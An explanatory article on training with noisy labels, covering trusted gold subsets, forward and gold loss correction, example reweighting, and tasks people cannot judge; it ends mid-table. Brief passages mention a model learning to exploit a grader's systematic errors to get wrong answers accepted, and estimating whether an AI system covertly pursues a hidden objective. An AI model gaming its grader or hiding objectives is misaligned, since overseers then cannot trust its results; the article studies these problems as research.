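# Trusted clean subsets for correcting noisy labels, and what replaces them when no human can judge the task

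## Noisy labels, trusted labels and tasks people cannot judge

Label noise is the machine-learning term for wrong answers in training data. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on many examples, such as the word "truck" for a photograph of one. Hiring experts to label millions of examples costs too much. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) describe two popular shortcuts: paying non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, or typing a keyword into an image search engine and using it as the label for every result. Both introduce errors. A large literature covers how to learn well despite them, and many of its methods rely on a small set of examples whose labels researchers have good reason to believe.

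### How a network learns a label, right or wrong

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Most modern ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with anywhere from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. For each input the network puts out one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Another function, the loss, measures how far those probabilities are from the recorded label. The common choice is cross-entropy:

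loss = −log(probability the network gave to the recorded label)

If the label is "truck" and the network gave "truck" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave "truck" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Training means lowering the average loss. The tool for this is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. The training program draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

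new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Then it draws another batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and a run may take hundreds of them.

This procedure does not check whether a label is true. If a photograph of a truck is labelled "automobile", the loss is lowest when the network gives "automobile" a probability of one, so the gradient pushes the network towards that answer. The push can be stronger than for a correct label, because a network that already classifies trucks well will have a large loss on the mislabelled truck, and large losses of this kind produce large corrections.

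Whether a network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, depends on its size. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Their networks still matched the random labels on 99 to 100% of the training photographs. On new photographs they scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is how many numbers describe each example. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 103,000 parameters, and one of the networks they trained had 1.6 million. A network has memorised a label if it fits the label without learning a rule that would carry over to new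 examples.

Most labels in a dataset are usually right. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, corrupted a chosen share of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and trained a small network on them for 200 epochs. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network still gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images at epoch 5. By epoch 200 it gave the wrong recorded digit for 98% of them. Over the same period, its accuracy on new images fell from 96.5% to 65.9% while its accuracy against the training labels rose from 59% to 99%, so anyone checking only the training labels would have missed the decline.

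The usual explanation, from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), is that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise the exceptions later. But in the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which computed each gradient from the whole training set instead of a small batch, the networks fitted the wrong labels sooner than the right ones. Memorising wrong labels doesn't always do much damage, either. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small language models on four-digit sums, 5% of them with wrong answers. The models first gave correct answers even for the corrupted sums, then memorised the wrong ones, and still solved new sums almost perfectly. Du and colleagues expect this ability to solve new sums to collapse eventually as the share of wrong answers rises.

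### Patterns of error

The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern as well as their number. Researchers describe this pattern with a noise matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each recorded label. Each cell holds the probability that an example of that true class receives that label. Here is a noise matrix for two classes, with invented numbers.

| True class | Recorded as "automobile" | Recorded as "truck" |
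|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to one. (Some authors swap the rows and columns, so the layout is worth checking.) Given 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 trucks, this labeller would on average record 1,200 automobiles, 250 of which are really trucks, and 800 trucks, 50 of which are really automobiles. So about 21% of the "automobile" labels and about 6% of the "truck" labels are wrong. Neither figure appears in the table, because the table gives the probability of each label for a given true class. Calculating the probability of each true class for a given label also requires knowing how common each class is. With ten classes the matrix has 100 cells, and estimating them for a real dataset is a separate problem.

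The simplest pattern is uniform noise, where every example has the same chance of getting a wrong label and all the wrong labels are equally likely. A crowd worker who clicks at random on some images would produce something close to it, and Baygorrea and Gomes produced it on purpose. Uniform noise does fairly little harm. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, their network at its best reached 86% accuracy on new digits, presumably because the errors were spread evenly across the other nine digits. An image of a 7 still had a 20% chance of being labeled "7", against about 9% for each of the other digits.

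In class-dependent noise, the chance of each error depends only on the example's true class. Patrini and colleagues mention dog breeds. A non-expert may confuse two similar-looking breeds, regardless of which dog is in the picture, but never mistake either for a poodle. The table above describes this kind of noise if every truck has the same 25% chance of being labeled an automobile.

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual example as well as its true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one even when both patients have the same disease. A single matrix can no longer describe the errors, because each X-ray in effect has its own matrix.

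Human labeling mistakes seem to depend mostly on the particular image, as in the X-ray example. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three workers labeling each photograph. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and 9% were wrong after a majority vote. The researchers then sorted the photographs of each true class into five groups of similar-looking images and compared the errors across groups. If the noise were class-dependent, the groups would differ only by chance, but they differed by far more (p was about 10⁻³⁶). The kind of noise also affected training. An ordinary network trained on artificial class-dependent errors with the same average noise matrix as the human errors scored 4.5 to 6 percentage points higher than one trained on the individual workers'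 labels.

Class-dependent noise nevertheless remains the standard assumption, largely because it makes the mathematics much easier. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that methods built on it have worked well even where the noise varies from example to example.

### Gold labels and their two uses

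A gold label is a label that people accept as correct and measure other labels against, but it may still be wrong. CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, contains photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but the workers Wei and colleagues hired tended to answer "man". Those answers counted as errors against the gold labels, even though "man" was also reasonable.

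A trusted subset is a small set of examples with gold labels, used in training to correct a larger, untrusted set. Any label in the untrusted set may be wrong, and nobody knows which. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a web scraper that produces untrusted data by labeling images from the text around them, while experts label a few images by hand. In one of the paper's settings, 5% of the training data is trusted, which for CIFAR-10 means 2,500 photographs with gold labels and 47,500 with untrusted labels.

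Gold labels can be used to train or correct a model, and to check whether the correction worked by scoring the finished model on examples held out of training. Hendrycks and colleagues defend their trusted subset by pointing out that practitioners already collect trusted data for validation and test sets (the data for tuning a model and for grading it), and could set a little aside for training. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) call the problem of fixing a biased training set ill-defined until someone specifies an unbiased test set.

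A method can train without true labels and still need them for evaluation. Baygorrea and Gomes compared 16 rules for deciding when to stop training. None of the rules used true labels, but they acknowledge using true labels to choose the best rule, by ranking all 16 on accuracy. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They checked their results against true labels many times while improving their methods, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They also note that nobody will have such labels for tasks that humans can't evaluate. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, acknowledge the same problem with their own tests of methods that train on easier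 tasks or on no labels at all.

### Why a gold label may be missing

Gold labels are often missing because nobody has paid for them. Diabetic retinopathy, for example, is an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. They look for details as small as bulges in the blood vessels, and they disagree a fair amount. According to *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), the field usually accepts adjudication, in which the graders go over a case until they all agree, as the best reference. Adjudication is slow and expensive, but a hospital with a large enough budget can get as many of these labels as it wants.

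Other labels come late. In an example from *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a bank learns that a borrower has defaulted months after it approved the loan. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at several days for most credit-card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical outcomes. The bank eventually learns the outcome of the loans it made, but it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

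Some questions have no single right answer. Two careful people can disagree about whether a post is hate speech because they draw the line in different places. The usual model assumes one true label that annotators sometimes miss, but Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, handle such tasks by allowing each annotator a separate true label. A majority vote would still produce one answer for every post, but a model trained on those answers may simply reproduce the majority's view, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns, and treating the minority's labels as noise would be a mistake. Canavan and colleagues similarly use political claims about what ought to be done, which a good method should score as neither clearly true nor clearly false.

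A task beyond human judgment has right answers, but even careful people with plenty of time and money can't reliably tell them from wrong ones. Burns and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, and ask whether the code is safe to run. Unlike the argument over hate speech, this question has a definite answer, because the code either would do serious damage or wouldn't. But paying for more reviewers won't settle it the way paying for more eye doctors settles a retinopathy grade, and waiting to see what happens would mean running code that may be dangerous.

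Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a closely related kind of task, the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Such a task lacks clear criteria for success, and human judgment on it is systematically flawed, so errors lean the same way instead of cancelling out. They contrast it with crisp tasks, like proving a mathematical result, where experts agree on what counts as correct, and with fuzzy tasks that are easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down the exact rule. Their main example of the hard kind is estimating, from many indirect and overlapping experiments, how likely it is that a new AI system is covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

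A task can have gold labels even if people judge it poorly. People are bad at telling an author's gender from a writing sample, and language models are far better at it, as the experiments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) illustrate. Researchers can still grade the answers because the author's gender is on record. No such record exists for the code. Tasks like that one appear to lack the trusted subset that so many noisy-label methods depend on. Researchers have proposed several replacements: outcomes that a computer can check, labels on easier tasks, agreement between judges, the consistency of a model's own answers, and human judgment with help from AI. The question is whether any of these can replace gold labels both for training a model and for checking whether the training worked.

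## Gold loss correction: measuring the noise with trusted examples

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced gold loss correction in 2018. They use a few thousand examples with trusted, or "gold", labels mainly to measure how the untrusted labels go wrong, and then train a network on the untrusted labels with a loss adjusted for those errors. The most obvious alternative, training only on the gold labels, works badly on CIFAR-10. When they trained a network on 2,500 photographs with gold labels, it misclassified 39.6% of new photographs.

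### Correcting the loss with a known noise matrix

Suppose the researchers already know the noise matrix C, where Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Patrini and colleagues described two ways to use such a matrix, and gold loss correction uses the one they call forward correction.

In ordinary training the network's output s, one probability per class, goes straight into the loss. In forward correction it passes through the matrix first:

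probability of label j = Σᵢ sᵢ × Cᵢⱼ

In matrix notation this is Cᵀs. The output s is now an estimate of the true class, and Cᵀs is an estimate of the recorded label. The cross-entropy compares the noisy label with Cᵀs, not with s. After training, the matrix is no longer needed, because the classifier predicts the class with the largest entry in s.

Take automobiles and trucks again, with a new set of invented numbers. Automobiles get the labels "automobile" and "truck" with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and trucks get them with probabilities (0.4, 0.6). For some photograph the network's output is s = (0.2, 0.8), so it is 80% confident that the picture shows a truck. Then:

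probability of the label "automobile" = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

probability of the label "truck" = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5

If half of the photographs like this one are labeled "automobile" and half "truck", the network already predicts the split correctly and can stay 80% confident in "truck". Without the correction, training on these labels would lower that confidence to 50%.

The gradient shows how this happens. For each training example, it pulls the output towards a target, which in ordinary cross-entropy is the recorded label with a probability of one. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the target under forward correction is the probability of each true class given the recorded label and the network's current output. For a photograph labelled "automobile" in the example, the target is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 for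 "automobile" and 0.64 for "truck". For one labelled "truck", it is 0.04 for "automobile" and 0.96 for "truck". The two targets average to (0.2, 0.8), which is already the network's output, so the pulls cancel.

Patrini and colleagues proved that this works in general under class-dependent noise, as long as the matrix is invertible. The classifier that minimises the corrected loss over the whole distribution of noisy data also minimises the ordinary loss over clean data. If both rows were (0.5, 0.5), the matrix would not be invertible. The labels would carry no information about the true class, and every possible s would fit them equally well.

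The other method, backward correction, multiplies the losses by the inverse of C. In the example, a photograph labelled "automobile" would get 1.2 times the ordinary loss for "automobile" minus 0.2 times the loss for "truck". Averaged over the noise, the corrected loss equals the clean loss exactly, which is a stronger guarantee than forward correction gives. But a loss with negative weights can fall without limit, and Feng and colleagues left the method out of their main analysis because of this instability. Forward correction also did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

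### Filling in the matrix

In practice, C has to be estimated. Many methods do this from the noisy data alone, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* still does so in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues used the trusted subset.

They first train an ordinary network on the untrusted data, errors included. This network learns to predict the label that an example is likely to carry, right or wrong. Then they run it on the trusted examples, one class at a time, and average its outputs. If Aᵢ is the set of trusted examples with gold label i, the estimate is

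Ĉᵢⱼ = average over x in Aᵢ of p̂(noisy label = j | x)

where p̂ is the first network's output. Say there are three trusted photographs of trucks, and the network gives the label "automobile" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.4, so the row for trucks is (0.4, 0.6). A real trusted subset would have more than three trucks, but not always many more. With 5% of CIFAR-100 trusted, each class has about 25 photographs.

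This doesn't require noisy labels for the trusted examples, because the first network estimates how the noisy labeller would have labelled each trusted photograph.

The derivation starts from the definition of Cᵢⱼ as an average over all inputs of class i:

p(noisy = j | true = i) = ∫ p(noisy = j | true = i, x) p(x | true = i) dx

Two substitutions turn this into the estimate. The trusted examples of class i replace the full range of inputs of that class, which is reasonable if they are a fair sample. And p(noisy | x) replaces p(noisy | true, x), because the first network takes only x as input. The second substitution requires the noisy and true labels to be independent given the input, so that once you have seen a photograph, learning its true class would not help you guess its recorded label. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because labellers don't usually have access to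 the true label.

The assumption also holds whenever the data are separable, meaning that each input has only one possible true label. If a photograph x can only be a truck, its true label is constant given x and therefore independent of the noisy label. Averaging p(noisy | true, x) over the possible true labels leaves only the term for "truck", so p(noisy | x) equals p(noisy | true, x).

Ambiguous inputs can bias the estimated rows. Suppose a picture is so small that it is equally likely to show an automobile or a truck, and the noise depends on which one it really shows. The first network can only learn the average of the two rows, which in the example is (0.65, 0.35), and that average goes into the estimate of whichever row matches the gold label. With many such pictures, the two estimated rows become more alike. In most of the 2018 experiments, the artificial noise did depend on the true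 label, because the researchers used that label to generate each wrong one. They suggest that the method still worked because nearly all of their images and texts had one clear answer.

A simpler estimate counts the first network's top answers on the trusted examples, but this can hide the noise completely. If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 on every truck, its top answer is always "truck", so the matrix row for trucks becomes (1, 0) when it should be (0.6, 0.4). Hendrycks and colleagues also tested this estimate, and it came second to theirs on most of the datasets.

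After filling in the matrix, the researchers train a second network from scratch. They apply the correction to untrusted examples and use the ordinary loss for trusted ones, whose labels need no correcting. Most of the benefit seems to come from the matrix. When they added trusted examples in the same way to a forward correction whose matrix came from noisy data alone, results got worse on several datasets.

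### What the method achieved in 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of six main datasets, three of images and three of text, at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Uniform corruption of strength m replaces a fraction m of the labels with random ones. Flip corruption assigns each class one wrong label, and each example in the class receives it with probability m. On CIFAR-100 they also used "hierarchical" corruption, which changes labels only within a group of related classes, so a bed may be labeled a couch but not a beaver.

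They summarised each method by the area under its error curve. The curve plots the error on new examples against the strength of the corruption, and Hendrycks and colleagues computed the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Since the strengths run from 0 to 1, the area is close to the average error across all of them. A network trained only on trusted examples never sees the corrupted labels, so its curve is flat and its area is the same as its error. These are the areas for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data trusted:

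| Training | Flips | Uniform corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples alone | 39.6 | 39.6 |
| All the data, no correction | 53.3 | 31.9 |
| Forward correction, matrix from noisy data alone | 38.6 | 9.1 |
| Gold loss correction | 6.6 | 9.0 |

Much of the 53.3 must come from the upper half of the range, where most untrusted labels are wrong, because a network that fits the majority will learn the wrong class once more than half of the labels in a class are flipped. Few real datasets are that bad. The corrected network can do so well in that half because wrong labels can still be informative. If every truck carries the label "ship" and no other class does, the labels carry as much information as correct ones, and a few trusted trucks are enough to decode them.

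Under uniform corruption, the gold labels made almost no difference, 9.0 against 9.1. The trusted subset helped much more when errors favored particular wrong classes. On CIFAR-100 with 5% trusted data, gold loss correction reduced the area under the error curve from 62.1 to 27.1 for label flips and from 50.9 to 34.8 for hierarchical corruption. It also beat the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues in every comparison.

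To find out how much a better matrix could help, the researchers replaced the estimated matrix with the true one, which they knew because they had corrupted the labels themselves. On CIFAR-100, with flips and 5% trusted data, this improved the area by 0.96 percentage points, so the matrix estimated from about 25 photographs per class was nearly as useful as the true one.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on Clothing1M, a dataset whose label errors were not introduced deliberately. It contains a million clothing pictures from online marketplaces with noisy labels, about 38% of them wrong by the estimate that Wei and colleagues cite, and 50,000 hand-labelled pictures. With all the hand labels as trusted data, the method reached 80.67% accuracy, against 78.24% for the previous best result and 79.03% for forward correction without the gold estimate, a modest gain for 50,000 gold labels.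 Its lead over distillation, a rival method, was much larger when both had only a small part of the hand labels.

Later methods have surpassed all these figures. In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, DivideMix, a 2020 method that uses no gold labels, reaches 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with half the labels corrupted at random. Ghiassi, Birke and Chen also found a weakness in the correction itself, in *Robust Learning via Golden Symmetric Loss of (un)Trusted Labels* (2023). On CIFAR-10 with 60% uniform noise, gold loss correction had a lower average error than a competing noise-tolerant loss, but did worse on hard classes such as cats and dogs. They combined the two losses and used the same matrix estimate to set the weight of each.

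Perfect knowledge of C adds less than a point, so any remaining problem has another cause. When Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the true matrix and kept training, accuracy rose early, then fell until it was no better than with no correction. It fell because the network memorised the labels. Patrini and colleagues' theorem applies to the whole distribution, in which similar photographs carry a mixture of labels, but a large network can fit each photograph separately, and each has just one label. In the worked example, the loss for a photograph labelled "automobile" is lowest when the network is certain of "automobile", because 0.9 is larger than 0.4. For one labelled "truck", it is lowest when the network is certain of "truck", because 0.6 is larger than 0.1. A network that memorises everything therefore ends up predicting the recorded labels, just as it would without the matrix.

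The remedy is to make it harder for the network to memorise noisy labels. With 90% random label noise on CIFAR-10, plain forward correction reached 42.9% accuracy. Feng and colleagues reached 82.5% by freezing a pretrained network, training only a simple classifier on top of it, and blending pairs of training examples.

### Labels from a weaker classifier

One of the 2018 experiments resembles supervision by a less capable judge, the situation that Burns and colleagues later studied with language models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with clean labels for only ten epochs and let it label the photographs. They didn't take its best guess. They drew each label at random from its output probabilities, after dividing its scores by 5 (a "temperature" of 5), which makes the probabilities much more even. Only 40% of the resulting labels were right. Then they trained new networks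 on these labels, together with a trusted subset, and recorded the percentage of errors on new photographs:

| Share of data trusted | Trusted examples alone | No correction | Distillation | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.9 | 28.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| 5% | 39.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| 10% | 31.3 | 25.9 | 17.8 | 19.2 |

The correction gained 1.4 points with 500 gold labels and 6.7 points with 5,000, but with 5,000 distillation did better. Distillation here means training a network on the gold labels alone and mixing its predictions into the untrusted labels, so it needs enough gold labels to train a decent network. On CIFAR-100, where the weak classifier's labels were right only 7% of the time, gold loss correction with 10% trusted data reduced the error from 66% to 56.6%.

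The 28.3% error rate on new photographs is more striking, because that network was trained on labels that were 60% wrong, with hardly any trusted data and no correction. The researchers conclude that the weak labels had little bias. The high temperature is probably the main reason, since it spread the mistakes over many classes, much as uniform noise does, and noise of that kind does fairly little harm. A less capable human judge tends to make the same mistake every time he meets the same difficulty, so labels made from the classifier's top answers would have imitated him more closely.

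The weak classifier had also learned from clean labels, so the experiment shows a strong network recovering information that came from those labels. This is useful if such labels exist, but it doesn't help us find them for a task that people can't judge.

The weak classifier saw only the photographs, so its labels satisfied the method's independence assumption exactly, unlike the artificial flips. The gains were still smaller than with the flips. Even a valid estimate of the matrix helps less when there is little bias to remove, or when a matrix is the wrong way to describe the errors.

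### Errors that one matrix cannot describe

Suppose 40% of the trucks are pickups, and the labellers call every pickup an automobile but label all the other trucks correctly. The average over all trucks is again (0.4, 0.6), the same row as if every truck had a 40% chance of a wrong label. The matrix is accurate in both cases, but it gives the right correction only when all trucks share the same risk.

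Every pickup in the untrusted data is labelled "automobile". That label gets a probability of 0.9 if the network predicts "automobile" with certainty, and 0.4 if it predicts "truck" with certainty. Training therefore pushes the network towards "automobile", and it learns the labellers' mistake.

The trusted pickups push the network toward "truck", because their labels are used without correction. If 5% of all pickups are trusted, and the network gives the same output for every pickup, the loss is lowest when the probability of "truck" is 9%. Without the correction it would be 5%. The network still classifies pickups as automobiles, even though the gold labels and the matrix are both right. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training on trusted examples lets the method cope with "a degree of instance-dependency". It would do so here if the trusted share were large enough, but at 5% the pickups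 with wrong labels outnumber the correctly labeled ones by nineteen to one.

The example is invented, but the crowd workers who labeled CIFAR-10 images for Wei and colleagues did confuse "truck" and "automobile" more often than any other pair of labels, in roughly 25 to 30% of cases.

The size of the problem depends on how much the error probabilities vary within a class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures this variation with a score that is zero when one matrix is enough. The score was above zero in every setting of the benchmark, and it did not always rise with the share of wrong labels, so a single matrix can fit a dataset poorly even when few labels are wrong. On medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods built on an estimated matrix did much worse when the noise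 depended on the example than when it was uniform.

### Newer attempts at a finer correction

The natural fix is to give each example its own matrix. But each example has only one true class and usually one recorded label, so researchers can't measure its matrix directly. They have to assume that similar examples have similar matrices, or make an equally strong assumption.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, trained a network that takes an example and puts out a matrix for it. Such a network needs training data in which both the true and the noisy label are known, and they had no gold labels. So they made a substitute. They treated an example as clean if its label matched the majority among its nearest neighbours, or if a classifier trained on the clean examples agreed with it. They then trained another network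 on the remaining, suspicious examples to imitate the noise, and used it to invent noisy labels for the clean ones. To repair a suspicious label, their system, Relabeler, picks the class y with the highest value of

p(y | x) × p(noisy label | x, y)

The first factor is how likely the class is for this input, and the second comes from the input's own matrix.

On CIFAR-10, with artificial instance-dependent noise in 40% of the labels, Relabeler left 7.5% of labels wrong, against 23.5% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100, it started with 20% wrong labels and ended with 20.3%, and only 38% of its changes were correct. The way it chooses clean examples is also weak, because it can accept consistent mistakes. If labellers call all pickups automobiles, a pickup's neighbours will be similar-looking pickups with the same wrong label, so the mistakes enter the clean set. A trusted subset checked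 by people would contain some pickups labelled "truck".

The same ideas are now used to train language models. One common method trains a model on people's choices between two answers, and some of those choices are mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a small network to estimate the probability of a mistaken choice, which can depend on the content and on how the two answers compare.

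El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, stayed closer to gold loss correction. In their setting a language model writes several answers to each question, an automatic grader marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. With two possible marks, the noise matrix comes down to two numbers, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts (ρ⁺) and the share of right answers it rejects (ρ⁻). The researchers measured both on about 1,500 grade-school maths problems with known answers, 20% of the training set, after altering half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. They then replaced each mark r by

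(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

One grader accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. The correction gives an accepted answer a reward of 1.67 and a rejected one −0.03, which makes the expected reward for a right answer 1. A small Llama model trained with this grader got 59.2% of new problems right, up from 52.5%. On programming tasks, with a different grader, the gains were 1.5 points or less.

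In the version of training that produced these gains, the formula only multiplies every difference between answers by about 1.7, because subtracting the group's average cancels the constant part. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but it can't change which answer in a group scores higher. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all questions and leave rates for particular kinds of question to future work.

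Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested what happens when the errors do belong to particular questions. They gave half of a set of maths problems wrong reference answers generated by a language model, then trained the same model on the set. A forward correction designed for this kind of training gave no consistent improvement over uncorrected training, even though they supplied it with the true error rates. Every method they tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. This is because the grader rejects the correct solution every time a question's reference answer is wrong, and an average error rate over all the questions doesn't identify which questions those are.

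Human errors had the same effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning plain questions into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original labels than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably close the gap here either, and it made one model's results significantly worse. Having people check the examples and repair each label by hand did help.

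In reinforcement learning, unlike with a fixed photograph collection, the grader's error rate can rise during training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, separate random grading errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce whatever property makes the grader accept a wrong answer, and the error rate then rises above the one researchers measured beforehand. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet tested these noise corrections against systematic errors.

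## Learning how much weight each example deserves

A noise matrix assigns every truck the same chance of being mislabeled, so it helps little when some trucks are far more likely than others to have a wrong label. Reweighting leaves the labels unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by its own weight. A larger weight makes the example count for more in training, and a weight of zero removes it.

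Older methods weight each example by the size of its loss, using one of two contradictory rules. The rule for datasets with wrong labels gives more weight to examples with small losses, because their labels fit what the network has learned so far. When the problem is a rare class, the other rule favors examples with large losses, because the network has seen too few of them. Ren and colleagues point out that both rules rest on wrong assumptions when a dataset has both problems. A large loss may come from a rare emergency vehicle or from an ordinary car with the wrong label. They instead define the best weights as those that produce a network with a low loss on a trusted subset.

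### Two nested problems

Let fᵢ(θ) be the loss on untrusted example i when the network has parameters θ, and let wᵢ be the example's weight. The inner problem is ordinary training with the weights held fixed:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

The outer problem chooses the weights by testing the resulting network on the M trusted examples, where fⱼᵛ is the loss on trusted example j:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises (1/M) Σⱼ fⱼᵛ(θ*(w))

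The weights can't be negative, because negative weights would make training unstable, as they do in backward correction.

Solving this exactly would mean training a network to the end for every candidate set of weights, and CIFAR-10 alone needs about 50,000 weights. Ren and colleagues look only one step ahead. At each training step their program draws a batch of untrusted examples and a batch of trusted ones. It gives each untrusted example a provisional weight εᵢ and considers the step that these weights would produce:

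θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σᵢ εᵢ gᵢ

Here α is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. Let g_v be the gradient of the average trusted loss. By the chain rule, as εᵢ rises from zero, the trusted loss changes at the rate

−α (g_v · gᵢ)

The dot product g_v · gᵢ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the trusted loss, so the example deserves weight. If it is negative, the step raises the trusted loss. The program therefore sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one:

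uᵢ = max(0, g_v · gᵢ)

wᵢ = uᵢ / Σₖ uₖ

If every uᵢ in a batch is zero, all the weights are zero and the batch contributes nothing. Otherwise, the program takes the real step with these weights, discards them, and starts again with the next batch.

Take a network with only two parameters and a trusted gradient of (1, 0). A batch of three untrusted examples might look like this:

| Gradient of the example | Dot product with (1, 0) | After clipping | Weight |
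|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0.5, −2) = (1.7, 0.4). With equal weights it would have been about (0.5, 0.67). Only the first entry affects the trusted loss here, so the weighted step lowers that loss more than three times as fast.

Ren and colleagues show that, in a simple layered network, the dot product is built from products of two similarities, one between the network's representations of two examples and the other between the corrections their labels produce. A truck labelled "automobile" looks like the trusted trucks, but its label produces an opposing correction, so it gets no weight. An image that resembles nothing in the trusted subset has a dot product near zero whether its label is right or wrong.

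### When the trusted labels contain the same mistake

This calculation does not check whether the trusted labels are correct. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives them equal probability, and the trusted label that produced the gradient (1, 0) is changed to the other class. The gradient then reverses to (−1, 0), and the three dot products become −2, 1 and −0.5. The weights become 0, 1 and 0, so the second example, which previously had no weight, now has all of it.

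Suppose the experts who checked the trusted subset made the same mistake as the labellers who call every pickup an automobile. An untrusted pickup labelled "automobile" then looks like the trusted pickups and pushes the model in the same direction, so its weight goes up. If a few untrusted pickups have the correct label, they push the model in the opposite direction and their weight goes to zero, whereas ordinary training would have used those labels.

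Random errors in the trusted subset do less harm. If a third of the trusted pickups have the wrong label, the average over them still points the right way when the network is undecided, but more weakly. The direction reverses if most of the trusted pickups are mislabeled, even if those mislabeled pickups are a tiny share of the trusted subset.

Even when the trusted labels are correct, reweighting can discount a wrong label but can't correct it. If the trusted pickups are labelled "truck" and all the untrusted ones "automobile", reweighting can drop the untrusted pickups so that they no longer push the network towards the mistake. Gold loss correction fails in this case when the trusted share is small. With reweighting, though, the only correct pickup labels are in the trusted subset, which Ren and colleagues also include in the training data.

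### Learned weights against random ones

Ren and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two ways. For uniform noise, they spread the wrong labels evenly over the other classes and used a trusted subset of 1,000 images. For "background flips", they changed every corrupted label to the same class, which imitates annotators who overlook objects and leave them in the background category. The trusted subset for these flips had 10 images per class. The table gives the percentage of new photographs that each network classified correctly.

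| Training | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
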